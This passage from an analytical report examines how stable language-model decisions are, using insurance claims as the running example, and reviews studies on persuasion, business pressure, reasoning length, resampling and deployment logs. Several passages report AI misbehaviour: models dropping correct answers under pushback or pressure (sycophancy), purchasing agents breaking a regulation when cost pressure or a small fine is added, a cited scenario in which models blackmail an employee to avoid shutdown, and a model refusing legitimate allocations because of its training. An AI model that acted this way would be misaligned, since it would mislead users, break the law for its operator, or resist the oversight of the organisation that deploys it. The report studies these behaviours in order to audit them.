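Attributing the same argument to the model raised the flip rate by 7.1 points on average. In systems that keep notes between sessions, an error in an old note could therefore carry extra weight.

Argument length made little difference on average. One-sentence arguments reversed 48.4% of answers and ten-sentence arguments reversed 50.2%. The two smaller Qwen models flipped about 10 percentage points more often with the longest arguments, while the three steadiest models flipped slightly less often, by amounts that could be due to chance. Length is therefore a poor measure of effort, and an auditor shouldn't assume that a decision that survives a long argument would also survive a short one.

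The flip rate depended far more on which model read the argument than on which model wrote it. How often a model refused to write wrong arguments also did not predict how well it resisted them. Llama-3.1-8B refused 41% of the requests to write one but changed its answer in response to nearly all of those it read. When Nikeghbal and colleagues selected the argument that had reversed the most models for each question, the average flip rate rose from 50.2% to 61.5%. Part of that increase comes from choosing the arguments by their success against the same seven models.

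The flip rate also varied widely by subject, from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 74.7% in professional law and 80.8% in moral disputes. Insurance claims that depend on the wording of a policy are probably more like law than arithmetic.

These rates are likely to overstate the effort-intensive part somewhat, because Nikeghbal and colleagues do not subtract the changes that repeating the question without an argument would produce. They also ran every model with its reasoning mode off and presented only one argument per conversation. Models might keep more of their correct answers if they reasoned before answering, and fewer if they faced several rounds of argument.

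### Emotional stories and business pressure

In comparison, the models in *The Paradox of Robustness* seem almost impossible to sway. Eight models decided loan applications, emergency triage cases and grade appeals under explicit rules. In one case, a mortgage applicant had a credit score of 672, but the rule required 680. One version of the case added a story about the danger of losing a home, and another added a passage of similar length on an irrelevant subject, such as a botanical garden.

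Overall, approval rates with the two kinds of text differed by 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.4. Stronger stories had no more effect than mild ones, and the result held when the prompt no longer told the models to ignore such material. But when the researchers altered a decisive fact, for example by raising the credit score to 700, the models reached the new correct decision 82.2% of the time. Most of the failures came from two grade appeals about documentation, and the rate was 97–100% in the loan and triage cases.

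These were clear cases, though. A score of 672 fails a minimum of 680 whatever else the applicant writes, so the model has little to weigh. Seven of the eight models did reverse decisions when the prompt contained a direct instruction to do so.

Models gave way much more often when the pressure matched a goal they already had. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to keep costs down. An environmental regulation covered purchases above $1,000, and certified suppliers charged nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt said that the regulation required certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied in every run.

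Telling the models that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400 reduced compliance from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five models stayed at 100%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. Managers and deadlines also had large effects. When the prompt stated the regulation only as a fact and mentioned the small fine, no model complied in more than 9% of runs under an urgent deadline. Some models rarely complied even without the deadline, such as Grok 4.1 Fast, which did so in 8% of runs. Grok's compliance rose from 8% to 92% when the prompt said that another company had been fined.

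Across all combinations of wording and fine, the models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. It is hard to infer a rate of rule-breaking from these figures because one of the three wordings said that certified suppliers were not mandatory. Each model also had at most 25 runs per combination, so small differences mean little.

Grok 4.1 Fast took part in both studies, and the emotional stories shifted its approval rate by only 1.1 points, within the range of chance. A likely explanation is that the loan rules made the stories irrelevant, while the purchasing assistant had to balance a regulation against an instruction to save money. Nobody has tested this on matched cases. Two other models show how much the kind of pressure matters:

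| Pressure | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business pressure (Park) | 15 of 60 decisions reversed | 1 of 60 decisions reversed |
| Emotional story (*The Paradox of Robustness*) | +0.7 points in approval rate | −0.2 points in approval rate |
| User states the opposite opinion (Huang and Zhang) | +38.1 points in changed verdicts | +13.1 points in changed verdicts |
| User mildly doubts the verdict (Huang and Zhang) | +4.7 points in changed verdicts | +21.7 points in changed verdicts |

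Claude Haiku 4.5 is the steadier of the two models under business pressure but the less steady when a user expresses mild doubt. Huang and Zhang also found that, across all their models, the ranking under stated opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking under doubts. A single resistance score would hide these differences, so an insurer should test the kinds of pressure its claimants and staff are likely to apply.

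### Good reasons and mere pressure

High effort to reverse a decision is desirable only if the model still responds to good reasons. One sentence saying that claim C's policy had lapsed should be enough to turn the approval into a refusal, but a manager who merely wants to pay out less this month should not be able to do so with any number of messages.

Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, separate the two by testing every combination of new evidence and pressure on the same question. For claim C, the evidence would be the lapsed policy and the pressure would be the manager's demand. Where there is no pressure, a neutral passage takes its place. Where there is no new evidence, the prompt instead contains a remark that points towards the same conclusion without adding any relevant fact, so the comparison measures the effect of the fact itself. Suppose the results are:

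| Approvals in 50 runs | No pressure | Pressure to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 50 | 12 |
| Policy had lapsed | 3 | 2 |

The effect of evidence is the average of the two drops between the rows, (47 + 10) / 2 = 28.5 runs, or 57 percentage points. The effect of pressure is the average of the two drops between the columns, (38 + 1) / 2 = 19.5 runs, or 39 points. The second average understates the problem because nearly all the runs with the lapsed policy ended in refusal even without pressure, so adding pressure could change almost nothing. Without new evidence, pressure cut approvals by 38 runs, or 76 points, so an auditor should look at that comparison separately.

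The direction in which a decision moves also matters. When Guo and Cui instructed models to resist pressure, some stopped following it, but others moved the opposite way. A score that rises as answers move away from the pressure would count both as resistance. If a model that handles claims moved the opposite way, it might become more likely to refuse a valid claim because the claimant had pleaded for it. Guo and Cui tested small open models on 36 scenarios, and the differences between models changed with the decoding settings and answer format. Their design is therefore more useful to an auditor than their rankings.

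An argument can act as evidence or as pressure. It may point to an exclusion in the policy that the model overlooked, or it may confidently misread the policy. An insurer can write both kinds, matched in length and tone, and check that only the sound one changes the decision. Nikeghbal and colleagues used only arguments for wrong answers, so a low flip rate in their study could come from good judgement or from a tendency to resist any argument, sound or not.

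There is some evidence that models can tell right decisions from wrong ones when challenged. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, one model responded to pushback by working out the answer again and correcting itself, although another gave up correct answers without showing any new work. Okamoto and colleagues had an employee ask the purchasing assistant, in neutral terms, to double-check its choice. Choices that followed the regulation survived 80–100% of the time, while those that broke it often changed to a certified supplier. This pattern held for most of the models.

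### Is resistance a strength or a loss of control?

Park regards decisions that cannot be reversed as a problem for the organisation that uses the model. The organisation remains answerable for its decisions, but the vendor's training determines which recommendations the model will give. Training that prevents harmful recommendations can also rule out legitimate ones, because both require the model to move away from its defaults. In Park's example, the law requires an organisation to allocate scarce medical resources on clinical grounds, but the model will not recommend this because of its training against discrimination. The organisation can then accept the model's choice, change vendors or stop using the model for that decision. Park also suggests that companies may hand their most contested decisions to a model because it settles them, and so lose the habit of settling such questions themselves.

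Safety researchers have the opposite concern, that a refusal which gives way to persistence offers little protection, since the people most determined to get harmful help are also the most likely to persist. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) argues that resilience is valuable when, for instance, several confident but mistaken agents outnumber a model. Under unanimous opposition, the stronger models in that study gave up their initial positions far less often than weaker ones. The study also found that models defended positions on values more firmly than positions on facts. That is hard to reconcile with the high flip rate that Nikeghbal and colleagues found for moral disputes, but their questions had a single correct answer, so the two studies may not be measuring the same thing.

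Park's experiment gives limited support to the claim about lost control. The added sentences described shareholders, competitors and a looming bankruptcy, but none gave a new fact about, for example, the contaminated food, so a model that still halts production may be weighing the risk sensibly. The prompts also didn't say that the company had considered the matter and adopted a different policy. Park concludes that better prompting is no remedy where no reversals occurred, but three short additions can show only that reversing the decision takes more than those three.

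Suppose an insurer decides after a flood to pay small claims without receipts, and writes this into the model's instructions. If the model still refuses those claims for lack of receipts, the insurer has lost control of its own policy. It has also lost control if the model drops the requirement in an ordinary month because a claimant objected three times. Reversing the model's decision should take little effort when the insurer changes the rule, but not when a claimant objects, because only the insurer is allowed to change it.

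The organisation's authority has limits too. A purchasing manager can raise a budget but can't waive an environmental law. Okamoto and colleagues found that blanket permission from a manager reduced compliance to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine. An auditor should therefore record how much effort each push takes and whether the person making it has the right to change the decision.

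## Whether long reasoning marks a difficult or unstable decision

Testing a single claim with repeats, rewordings and counter-arguments can take hundreds of runs. When a model reasons before it answers, one run provides other evidence, such as the number of reasoning tokens, any visible rechecking of the conclusion and how hesitant the wording is. If borderline claims made the model reason for longer, an insurer could find them by running each claim once.

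### Why people take longer over close decisions

People usually take longer to choose between options that are nearly equal. Psychologists explain this with models of evidence accumulation. In the simplest version, a person keeps a running total of small, noisy pieces of evidence. Evidence for approval raises the total, evidence for refusal lowers it, and the person decides when the total reaches an upper or lower threshold. In a clear case, the total moves quickly to one threshold. When the options are nearly equal, it wanders, so the decision takes longer and chance has more influence on the outcome.

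This model gives an exact relation between time and margin. If $g$ is the margin implied by how often the person chooses each option, the average decision time relative to an exact tie is

$$\frac{T}{T_{\text{tie}}} = \frac{\tanh(g/2)}{g/2}$$

A case that splits 54 to 46, like claim B, takes almost exactly as long as an even split. One that splits 73 to 27 takes 92% as long, and one that splits 95 to 5 takes 61% as long. So even in theory, decision time is a poor way to tell an even split from a moderately lopsided one.

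Time also depends on how cautious the person is. Wang (2026) points out in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* that accumulation models separate the state of the evidence from the rule for stopping. Someone who sets the thresholds twice as far from the starting point doubles the margin on every case. The 73/27 case becomes an 88/12 case and takes about 3.3 times as long. Deliberation can therefore be long because the case is close, which makes the choice inconsistent, or because the person is cautious, which makes it consistent.

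### Reasoning length and human response time

*Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) compared people and models on a task with no correct answer. Each of 1,854 people saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. Together they made 27,810 decisions. Six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the same pairs.

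Davidson controlled the difficulty by varying the slurs in the posts. When only one post in a pair contained a racist slur, the slur was enough to settle the choice. When both contained the same slur, the judge had to consider other details, such as the topic or the number of likes. People took about 31% longer on pairs with the same slur, and the models used between 51% and 306% more reasoning tokens.

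How closely the two measures matched depended on whether Davidson compared single decisions or averages over similar ones:

| What Davidson compared | Correlation between human time and reasoning length |
|---|---|
| Single pairs of posts | 0.15–0.19 |
| Averages for pairs with the same slurs, topics and user identities (about six pairs each) | 0.35–0.41 |
| Averages for pairs with the same slurs and topics | 0.74–0.80 |
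| Averages for pairs with the same slurs | 0.85–0.93 |

Averaging over random groups of pairs left the correlation at 0.14–0.19, so averaging alone did not produce the increase. The correlation for single pairs is low partly because one person's response time includes reading speed and distraction. Davidson estimates that a predictor based on the separate effects of all the varied features would reach a correlation of only about 0.26.

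An insurer could therefore learn more from the average reasoning length for a type of claim, such as water damage with an unclear cause, than from the token count of one claim. Single counts were still somewhat informative. On the fifth of pairs where a model reasoned longest, it chose the same post as the human judge 51–63% of the time, compared with 75–95% on the fifth where it reasoned least. Guessing would give 50%. But only one person judged each pair, so the low agreement may mean that people would have disagreed with each other too. The experiment also didn't measure how often a model would change its choice if it judged the same pair again.

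### Where the link weakens

A smaller study, *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026), found much less correspondence. It had five language models choose which of two options was closer in meaning to a given word, a task Italian speakers had done in an earlier study. Either the options or the given word were pseudowords, invented strings that look like Italian but have no meaning. For two of the models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the study compared reasoning length with how long the Italian speakers had taken and how evenly their answers had split.

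Only three of the sixteen correlations were statistically significant, all for o4-mini, and none of these links appeared in both experiments. Chance alone would produce about one significant correlation. Each experiment had only 50 items, so a correlation had to reach about 0.28 to be significant, and weaker links could have gone undetected.

The answers themselves were unstable. The o4-mini model gave the same answer in all three runs on 16–32% of the items, depending on the experiment and prompt, while three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time. Some of this variation may come from changes in presentation between runs, because even a model with deterministic decoding gave the same answer every time on only about half of the items. Chen and colleagues did not compare reasoning length with these changes of answer, which would have tested more directly whether length can identify unstable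 decisions.

Long reasoning can also mean that a model is stuck. Wang reanalysed data from people and six reasoning models on puzzles with correct answers. Visual puzzles that took people longer also tended to elicit longer reasoning from the models. But among attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. On a set of intuitive-reasoning questions, the models' failed attempts were about 39% longer than their successful ones. Wang suggests that people often give up when they stop making progress, whereas models keep writing.

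The pattern was less clear on a third task, relational reasoning, where each model made only five to eight errors and the direction of the pattern for the models depended on the method of analysis. Wang also had only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so the comparison is mostly between different models and doesn't establish that a given model's longer runs are less reliable than its shorter ones. An insurer could check this by running a claim 50 times and comparing the lengths of the runs ending in approval with those ending in refusal.

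A long reasoning trace about a claim may mean that the reasons for and against the claim are closely balanced, or that the model has difficulty with a question whose answer is clear. In the second case, the model might still reach the same wrong decision every time.

### Rechecking and hesitant language

The moral-judgement study described earlier also tested four reasoning models (o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B), which changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall. In the standard models, 22–28% of verdicts changed between pairs of structured prompts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude from this comparison that reasoning did not remove the instability. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in other ways and there is no separate noise floor for the reasoning models.

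Three of the four models produced visible reasoning, for a total of 9,831 traces. Another model marked whether each trace contained rechecking, such as reconsidering a first impression or testing another interpretation. It found rechecking in 45.8% of the traces, and its labels matched human raters' labels on 87% of a validation sample. Verdicts agreed across instructions in 37.9% of scenarios where rechecking appeared under all three sets of instructions, compared with 76.2% of scenarios where it never appeared.

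Rechecking was therefore a useful warning sign, but it probably did not cause the changes. A dilemma in which both sides have a point gives a model a reason to reconsider and also makes its verdict easier to change. The models agreed with each other on 81.7% of the scenarios with little rechecking but only 24.6% of those with a lot, which suggests that the difficulty lay in the scenarios.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also report that when one model rechecked on a scenario, the others did so 85.2% of the time. This could be close to chance. If a model counts as rechecking when it does so under any of the three sets of instructions, random rechecking in 45.8% of traces would give 84%. To find out whether rechecking itself makes a verdict less stable, researchers would have to encourage or suppress it on the same scenario and count how often the verdict changes.

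Even without any rechecking, the verdict changed in 23.8% of scenarios. An insurer that tested only the claims with visible rechecking would miss these.

Hesitant language in the final explanation is even less useful as a warning of an unstable decision. In the standard models, retelling a dilemma from another point of view flipped more verdicts than any other change to the story, yet the explanations became slightly more confident. For the third-person version, the shift was equivalent to one extra confident word, or one fewer hedge, in about 1,200 words, which few readers would notice. Hedging within the reasoning may be more informative, since Wang found more of it in failed attempts at the visual puzzles than in successful attempts of the same length.

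### Does more reasoning make decisions steadier?

If extra reasoning worked like a higher threshold in the accumulation model, raising a language model's effort setting would make its decisions steadier. The best direct test so far found no such effect, although there was little room for one to appear. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave Claude Opus 5 eighteen workplace and personal dilemmas at five effort settings. The model answered each dilemma with a single letter 40 times per setting, and the researchers swapped the order of the two options in half of the runs.

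They measured how concentrated the choices were, from 0 for an even split to 1 for the same choice every time. They also counted the dilemmas on which the model mostly gave the same letter in both orders of the options, a pattern that suggests it was responding to their position.

| Effort setting | Runs with any reasoning | Concentration | Dilemmas with the same letter in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
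| Low | 0 of 720 | 0.947 | 1 of 18 |
| Medium | 0 of 720 | 0.961 | 0 of 18 |
| High | 24 of 720 | 0.956 | 1 of 18 |
| Extra high | 81 of 720 | 0.925 | 0 of 18 |
| Maximum | 157 of 720 | 0.936 | 0 of 18 |

A concentration of 0.94 corresponds to a split of 97 to 3, so the choices were already very consistent at the lowest setting. Even at maximum effort, the model answered 78% of requests without any reasoning, which would have diluted any benefit. The setting changed how often the model reasoned, so the experiment could not test whether longer reasoning helps once it starts. With Korean prompts and reasoning switched on explicitly, the same model reasoned in 68% of runs. An operator who wants to know how much a model reasons should therefore count the reasoning tokens rather than rely on the setting's name.

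Other models in the study showed some sign of benefiting from reasoning. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran through software that limited its reasoning, it mostly gave the same letter in both option orders on each of the 18 dilemmas. When it could reason freely, it did so on only 4. Repeating the dilemmas in a fixed order would not reveal this. However, Won and colleagues also changed the connecting software between these runs, so the drop may not be due to reasoning alone. They turned reasoning on without changing the software for two other models, and the number of such dilemmas fell from 7 to 4 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 5 to 3 for Claude Sonnet 5. A model with no preference would score about 6 by chance, so these two drops may mean little. Neither model's choices became more concentrated.

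Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested instead whether effort changes the average judgement. Five models judged cases at low, medium and high effort in which a rule's wording can conflict with its purpose. In one case, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent noise, and a blind customer brings a quiet guide dog.

Three of the five models showed no detectable change between effort settings. GPT-OSS 120B found violations more often at low effort, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave about an eighth less weight to the rule's wording at high effort than at low. Insurance claims often involve the same conflict, so changing the effort setting of a model like Sonnet 5 could change which claims it approves. Nunes and colleagues did not measure whether a model decided the same case differently when given it again.

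Telling a model to think longer is also different from giving it more computation. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the models answered with a single token, so the time mentioned in the prompt could not change how much computation they used. In cases that broke only the rule's wording, Gemini Pro 1.5 still found a violation 54% of the time when the prompt allowed four seconds and 70% when it required fifteen seconds of reflection. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 showed no effect. An instruction to "think carefully" should therefore be tested like any other rewording.

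### Finding where a decision becomes fixed

Token counts and rechecking are indirect signs. Resampling measures how the likely decision changes as the model reasons. An auditor takes a finished reasoning trace, cuts it after a given sentence, and has the model continue from there many times. The share of continuations that end in approval is the chance of approval at that point. The effect of sentence $i$ is the change it makes to this chance:

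$$\text{effect}_i = P(\text{approve} \mid \text{sentences } 1 \text{ to } i) - P(\text{approve} \mid \text{sentences } 1 \text{ to } i-1)$$

Suppose a run of claim B ended in refusal, and the insurer resamples it at five points:

| Last sentence kept | Approvals in 100 continuations |
|---|---|
| None | 54 |
| A summary of the claim | 55 |
| "The pipe had leaked for several weeks." | 31 |
| "The policy excludes gradual damage." | 4 |
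| "I should refuse this claim." | 0 |

The top row shows an ordinary repeat test. The decision becomes nearly fixed once the model mentions the exclusion, well before it writes the refusal. The insurer can then check whether the exclusion applies. If it does, the model probably overlooked it in the runs that ended in approval, and a clearer instruction might make the decision stable.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used this method on several kinds of decision. In one experiment, a small reasoning model answered exam questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option B. The researchers selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each question, a reasoning trace that never mentioned the hint. They then moved the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue.

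As more sentences were moved, the model gave the hinted answer more often. The increase was usually gradual, so the decision often did not become fixed at any single sentence. The word "Wait", a common sign of rechecking, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. An outside influence can thus change a decision while making the reasoning look less hesitant.

A stated reason may also have little effect on the outcome. In a scenario where models could blackmail an employee to avoid being shut down, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation hardly affected the decision, while sentences that planned the blackmail affected it more. To measure a sentence's effect, they had to remove its idea repeatedly, because models often restated it later in different words. Inserting handwritten sentences usually had little effect, but replacements that the model generated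 at the same point could change decisions substantially. An auditor who tests a trace by writing new sentences into it may therefore underestimate how much the reasoning affects the decision.

Their test on job applications is closest to an insurer's problem. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. The researchers used eight prompts on which its answers varied, and on average 46% of the answers favoured an interview. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified were among those that pushed most strongly towards rejection. After seeing such a result, an employer could decide whether overqualification should count and add that decision to the instructions.

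Resampling takes more computation than the repeat test it extends. Generating 100 continuations from each sentence of a 40-sentence trace takes 4,000 partial runs for one claim. Resampling also requires access to the full reasoning and a way to restart the model partway through, which some commercial services don't offer. OpenAI hides o3-mini's reasoning, for example, and Davidson got only a summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The method therefore suits a few important borderline claims on an open model.

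### Choosing which cases to test

Reasoning length and rechecking are most useful when an insurer can't test every claim. Suppose the model rechecked every time on 300 claims and never on another 300, and that its decisions are unstable at the same rates as in the moral dilemmas. Testing under different instructions would find about 186 unstable decisions in the first group and 71 in the second. The insurer would find unstable decisions more than twice as fast by starting with the first group, but the 71 are too many to leave untested. It should also test a random sample of claims with short, confident reasoning, which would show how well reasoning length and rechecking predict instability in its own claims.

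Token counts are comparable only between similar claims handled by the same model at the same setting. Davidson's posts were all about the same length, but a claim file can be anywhere from one page to forty, and a long file may lead to long reasoning even when the decision is obvious. Comparing each claim with others of its type and size reduces this problem.

Short reasoning doesn't show that a decision will withstand an argument, so the insurer has to argue against approvals like those of claims A and C to tell them apart.

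## Estimating stability from deployment records

The tests so far let an auditor run a claim as often as necessary. A deployed system usually decides each claim only once, so an auditor can't tell from its log how close any one claim was, or how many of the claims were close, even if the log covers a million of them.

### Two systems with the same log

Suppose an insurer compares two systems. In system X, every claim has a 90% chance of approval each time the model decides it. In system Y, the model always approves the same 90% of claims and always refuses the other 10%. Approvals make up 90% of the decisions in both logs. A claimant refused by system X would probably succeed on another try, while one refused by system Y would be refused every time.

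Running each claim a second time separates the two systems. Let $p$ be the chance that the model approves a particular claim. Two independent runs disagree if one approves and the other refuses. This can happen in two orders, each with probability $p(1-p)$, so the chance of disagreement is $2p(1-p)$. The expected disagreement $D$ is the average of this over all claims:

$$D = E[2p(1-p)] = 2\mu(1-\mu) - 2\,\text{Var}(p)$$

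Here $\mu$ is the average approval rate and $\text{Var}(p)$ is the variance in the chance of approval across claims. Every claim in system X contributes 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, so the runs disagree on 18% of claims. In system Y, $p$ is always 0 or 1, so the runs never disagree.

In statistics, data identify a quantity if every explanation compatible with the data gives it the same value. *Waiting Buys Exactly Two Moments* (2026), a study of when to allocate treatment to people at risk, finds that the first period of observation identifies only the average risk. Similarly, a log with one decision per claim identifies $\mu$ but not $\text{Var}(p)$, however long the log is.

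The log does limit $D$ to at most $2\mu(1-\mu)$, because a variance can't be negative. This limit is 18% for a system that approves 90% of claims and just under 2% for one that approves 99%.

Changing the temperature can turn a system like Y into one like X. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of test results into differences between questions and differences between runs of the same question. On CRUXEval, a set of programming questions, comparisons between models had about the same total variance at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. Most of it came from differences between questions at 0.2 and from differences between runs at 0.8. This change could not have been detected with only one answer per question. Wang measured whether answers were correct, so the proportions may differ for decisions such as approvals.

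### What a third run adds

Two runs per claim identify the average disagreement but not how it is spread over the claims. Suppose the log again shows 90% approvals, and a second run disagrees on 9% of claims. At least two explanations fit:

- Half of the claims have a 90% chance of approval. The model always approves another 45% and always refuses 5%.
- The model decides 18% of the claims by an even coin toss. It always approves 81% and always refuses 1%.

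Three runs would produce a mixed record for 13.5% of claims under either explanation. Under the coin-toss explanation, half of these records would contain two approvals, compared with nine in ten under the other explanation. A third run therefore shows whether the unstable claims lean towards approval or refusal.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives the general rule. With $t$ runs per claim, the results depend only on the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^t$. Even with unlimited claims, no method can guarantee an average error below $1/(4t)$ in the estimated approval chances, which is 12.5 percentage points for two runs and 2.5 for ten.

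Treating each claim's observed approval rate as its true approval chance produces a larger error than this limit requires. If an auditor ran system X twice on each claim, this method would give the claims chances of 100%, 50% and 0%, although all of them have a 90% chance. Its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) show in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* that it is better to choose the spread of chances that makes the whole set of records most probable. When claims greatly outnumber the runs per claim, the error of that estimate shrinks in proportion to the number of runs.

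The spread also affects how an auditor should read a single record. In system X, about 1% of claims would be refused in both of two runs, and each of those would still have a 90% chance of approval next time. In system Y, a claim refused twice will never be approved. The insurer therefore needs results from many claims to interpret any one claim's record.

### Rerunning a random sample

The insurer can estimate stability most reliably by rerunning a random sample of real claims, without letting the second decision affect the claimant. Wang points out that this is hardly possible with people, who can't forget their earlier answers. A model in a new session has no record of the first decision unless the input contains one.

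If the system looks up the account again during a rerun, the input will often contain the original decision, because the account history now shows that the insurer approved the claim. The rerun should use the saved input, with payments and messages switched off. The insurer should choose claims to rerun at random, so that approvals and refusals have the same chance of being chosen.

Cached replies can also distort estimates of stability. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to account for providers' caches, since a cached reply would look like perfect agreement. In a spot check in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a general language model judged 82 pairs twice, with the cache bypassed the second time, and the two runs agreed on only 71 pairs.

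An insurer has to keep each rerun linked to its own claim. If it compares only the overall approval rate from one rerun of the sample to the next, a claim that changes from approved to denied cancels out one that changes from denied to approved. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, Wang found that estimates based on the totals had about 500 times the variance of estimates made question by question.

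*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) shows how much variation can be missed when each decision is made only once. Models analysed each of 40 samples of simulated financial data three times, reaching a yes-or-no conclusion each time. Half of the samples contained no real effect and half contained a weak one.

| Model | Chance that two runs disagree | Share of the variance of a single conclusion due to reruns |
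|---|---|---|
| Opus | 12% | 26% |
| Sol | 15% | 41% |
| Terra | 20% | 46% |

On the scale in the last column, system X would score 100% and system Y 0%. The study describes this breakdown as exploratory, and 40 samples is a small number. Even so, the difference is large for a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. Its three runs all agreed on 45% of the samples without an effect and 15% of those with one. Three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time.

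A random rerun has little selection bias, but it shows only the effects of factors that vary between the runs, so it can miss the effects of server restarts and option order.

### Retries and near-duplicates

Claimants sometimes test a decision again by resubmitting the same claim. Most resubmitted claims were refused the first time, because claimants have no reason to resubmit an approved claim. In system X, 90% of the resubmitted refusals would turn into approvals. An analyst who took 90% as the system's overall rate of disagreement would overstate that rate fivefold.

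This part of the bias is easy to correct. Across many claims, a refusal followed by an approval is exactly as likely as an approval followed by a refusal. If $r$ is the share of refused claims that the model would approve on an unchanged second run, then

$$D = 2(1-\mu)\,r$$

For system X this gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, the correct 18%.

The harder problem is that only some refused claimants try again. Suppose a system refuses 100 of 1,000 claims, 40 of the 100 claimants resubmit without changing anything, and 20 of those 40 succeed. If the other 60 would have succeeded at the same rate, $r$ is 50% and the disagreement is 10%. The disagreement is 4% if none of the 60 would have succeeded, and 16% if all of them would have.

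People with strong claims probably retry more often, which makes $r$ look too high. Many also add a missing receipt or explain the damage better when they retry, so a later approval may be a correct response to new evidence. These biases can also make $r$ look too low, for instance if the most persistent claimants have the weakest claims.

Some systems keep only the latest decision. A claim with a 10% chance of approval on each attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the claimant stops at the first success, the log will contain only that approval, which will look the same as one granted on the first attempt.

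Near-duplicate cases, such as two claims for the same model of windscreen, allow comparisons without anyone having designed a test. If the model approves one and refuses the other, the cause may be chance or a small difference between the claims, so comparing them tends to overestimate the variation between identical runs. The pairs also come mainly from routine claims, because unusual claims have no near-duplicates, and unusual claims may well be less stable. The insurer should search for pairs without looking at the decisions, because people notice and report the pairs that were decided differently.

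### Appeals

An appeal usually goes to a person, so a successful one shows that the person disagreed with the model, not that the model's decision was unstable. The model might have wrongly refused the claim every time. Appeals can also fail to reveal an unstable decision. The model approved claim B in 27 of 50 runs, but a claimant who happened to get one of those approvals would accept it and not appeal.

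Appeals come mostly from people whose claims were refused and who know the procedure and have time to use it. A low appeal rate may therefore mean only that appealing is difficult. Appeals are more useful for finding wrong decisions than unstable ones, although an insurer can rerun the appealed claims to learn which decisions were also unstable.

### Logged probabilities

If a model decides in a single token at a temperature of 1, the log can record $p$. The average of $2p(1-p)$ over the log then estimates the disagreement without any reruns. The log would show 0.9 for every claim for system X, and only zeros and ones for system Y.

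When a model reasons before deciding, the estimate will usually be too low, because the final probability doesn't include the uncertainty over which line of reasoning the model follows. A decision with a high probability can also depend on the order of the options, as the results for GPT-6 Luna Decisions showed.

The probabilities vary a little between calls. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the decision model Jev judged the same chemistry answers five times, and between 4.2% and 35.8% of judgments had exactly the same probability each time, depending on the question format. This variation matters if the insurer uses a threshold, such as sending every claim below 0.8 to a person, because a claim at 0.79 could be at 0.81 on the next call. Subramanian made repeat calls in which the choices almost never changed, and gives the same warning about thresholds.

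### Pooling similar claims

A statistical model can pool claims with similar features and estimate the approval rate for each kind, but the original problem remains within each group, because the rate doesn't show how stable each decision was. If the system approves nine of ten similar claims for water damage, each may have had a 90% chance of approval, or the tenth may contain a detail that always leads to refusal.

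Pooling can still lower the ceiling on disagreement. Suppose the 10% of claims that system Y always refuses are exactly those with a lapsed policy. If the analyst groups claims by whether the policy had lapsed, one group has no approvals and the other has no refusals. The ceiling is then zero in both groups, so the decisions must have been stable. No such split exists for system X. Pooling can therefore support the conclusion that decisions were stable, but a mixed group does not show that they were unstable. The analyst has to check the split on new claims, because a group of one claim always looks consistent.

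In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used four medical tasks to ask models how likely a patient was to have a condition and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then pooled each model's decisions to estimate how much weight its choices implied for a missed illness relative to a false alarm. The method needs the stated probabilities to distinguish a model that ruled out an illness because it assigned it a low probability from one whose choices put little weight on missing it. Ordinary logs don't contain these probabilities.

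The method also uses the logit model described earlier, with a random term for whatever the costs don't explain. That term includes both variation between runs and features of the case that the analyst did not record, so one decision per case is not enough to distinguish system X from system Y. Multiplying all the costs and the random term by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged, so Yamin and colleagues report only ratios of costs. An insurer could use these ratios to check whether the language model's priorities match its own, but would still need to run the same cases repeatedly to measure stability.

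### Why records rarely reveal the effort to reverse

All of these sources concern how often a decision changes without pressure, so they can't tell claims A and C apart.

Claimants who can write back to the model dispute only refusals, so the log may hold thousands of attempts to reverse refusals and none to reverse approvals like C. Attempts to reverse approvals would have to come from staff.

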